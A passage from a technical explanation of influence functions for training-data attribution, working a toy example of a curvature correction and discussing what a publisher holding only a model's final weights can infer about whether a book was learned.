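where $H_z$ is the Hessian of that example's loss. This approximates the gradient at the point that further training would reach. In the toy problem with the examples 2, 4 and 9, suppose training stops at 6 instead of 5. The ordinary influence function estimates that removing the 9 changes $\theta$ by −1. The gradient of the 9 is −6, its curvature is 2 and $\Delta$ is −1, so the corrected gradient is −8 and the estimate becomes −1.33. This is the same as the influence function at the true minimum, although it still falls short of the actual shift of −2. Wei and colleagues did not use the correction in their main experiments.

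Further training cannot show how the original model would have turned out if it had never seen a given example. Like any warm start, it leaves in place whatever the model learned from that example alone, so the measured sensitivity to the example can be zero. If a publisher has only the final weights, none of these methods can rule out that the model learned something from a book and retained it.

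The publisher may not have the rest of the training data either. With the weights and the text of the book, it can compute the book's gradient and the dot product of that gradient with a test gradient. An influence function also requires the curvature of the training loss, which the publisher would have to estimate from other text that it hopes is similar to the original data.
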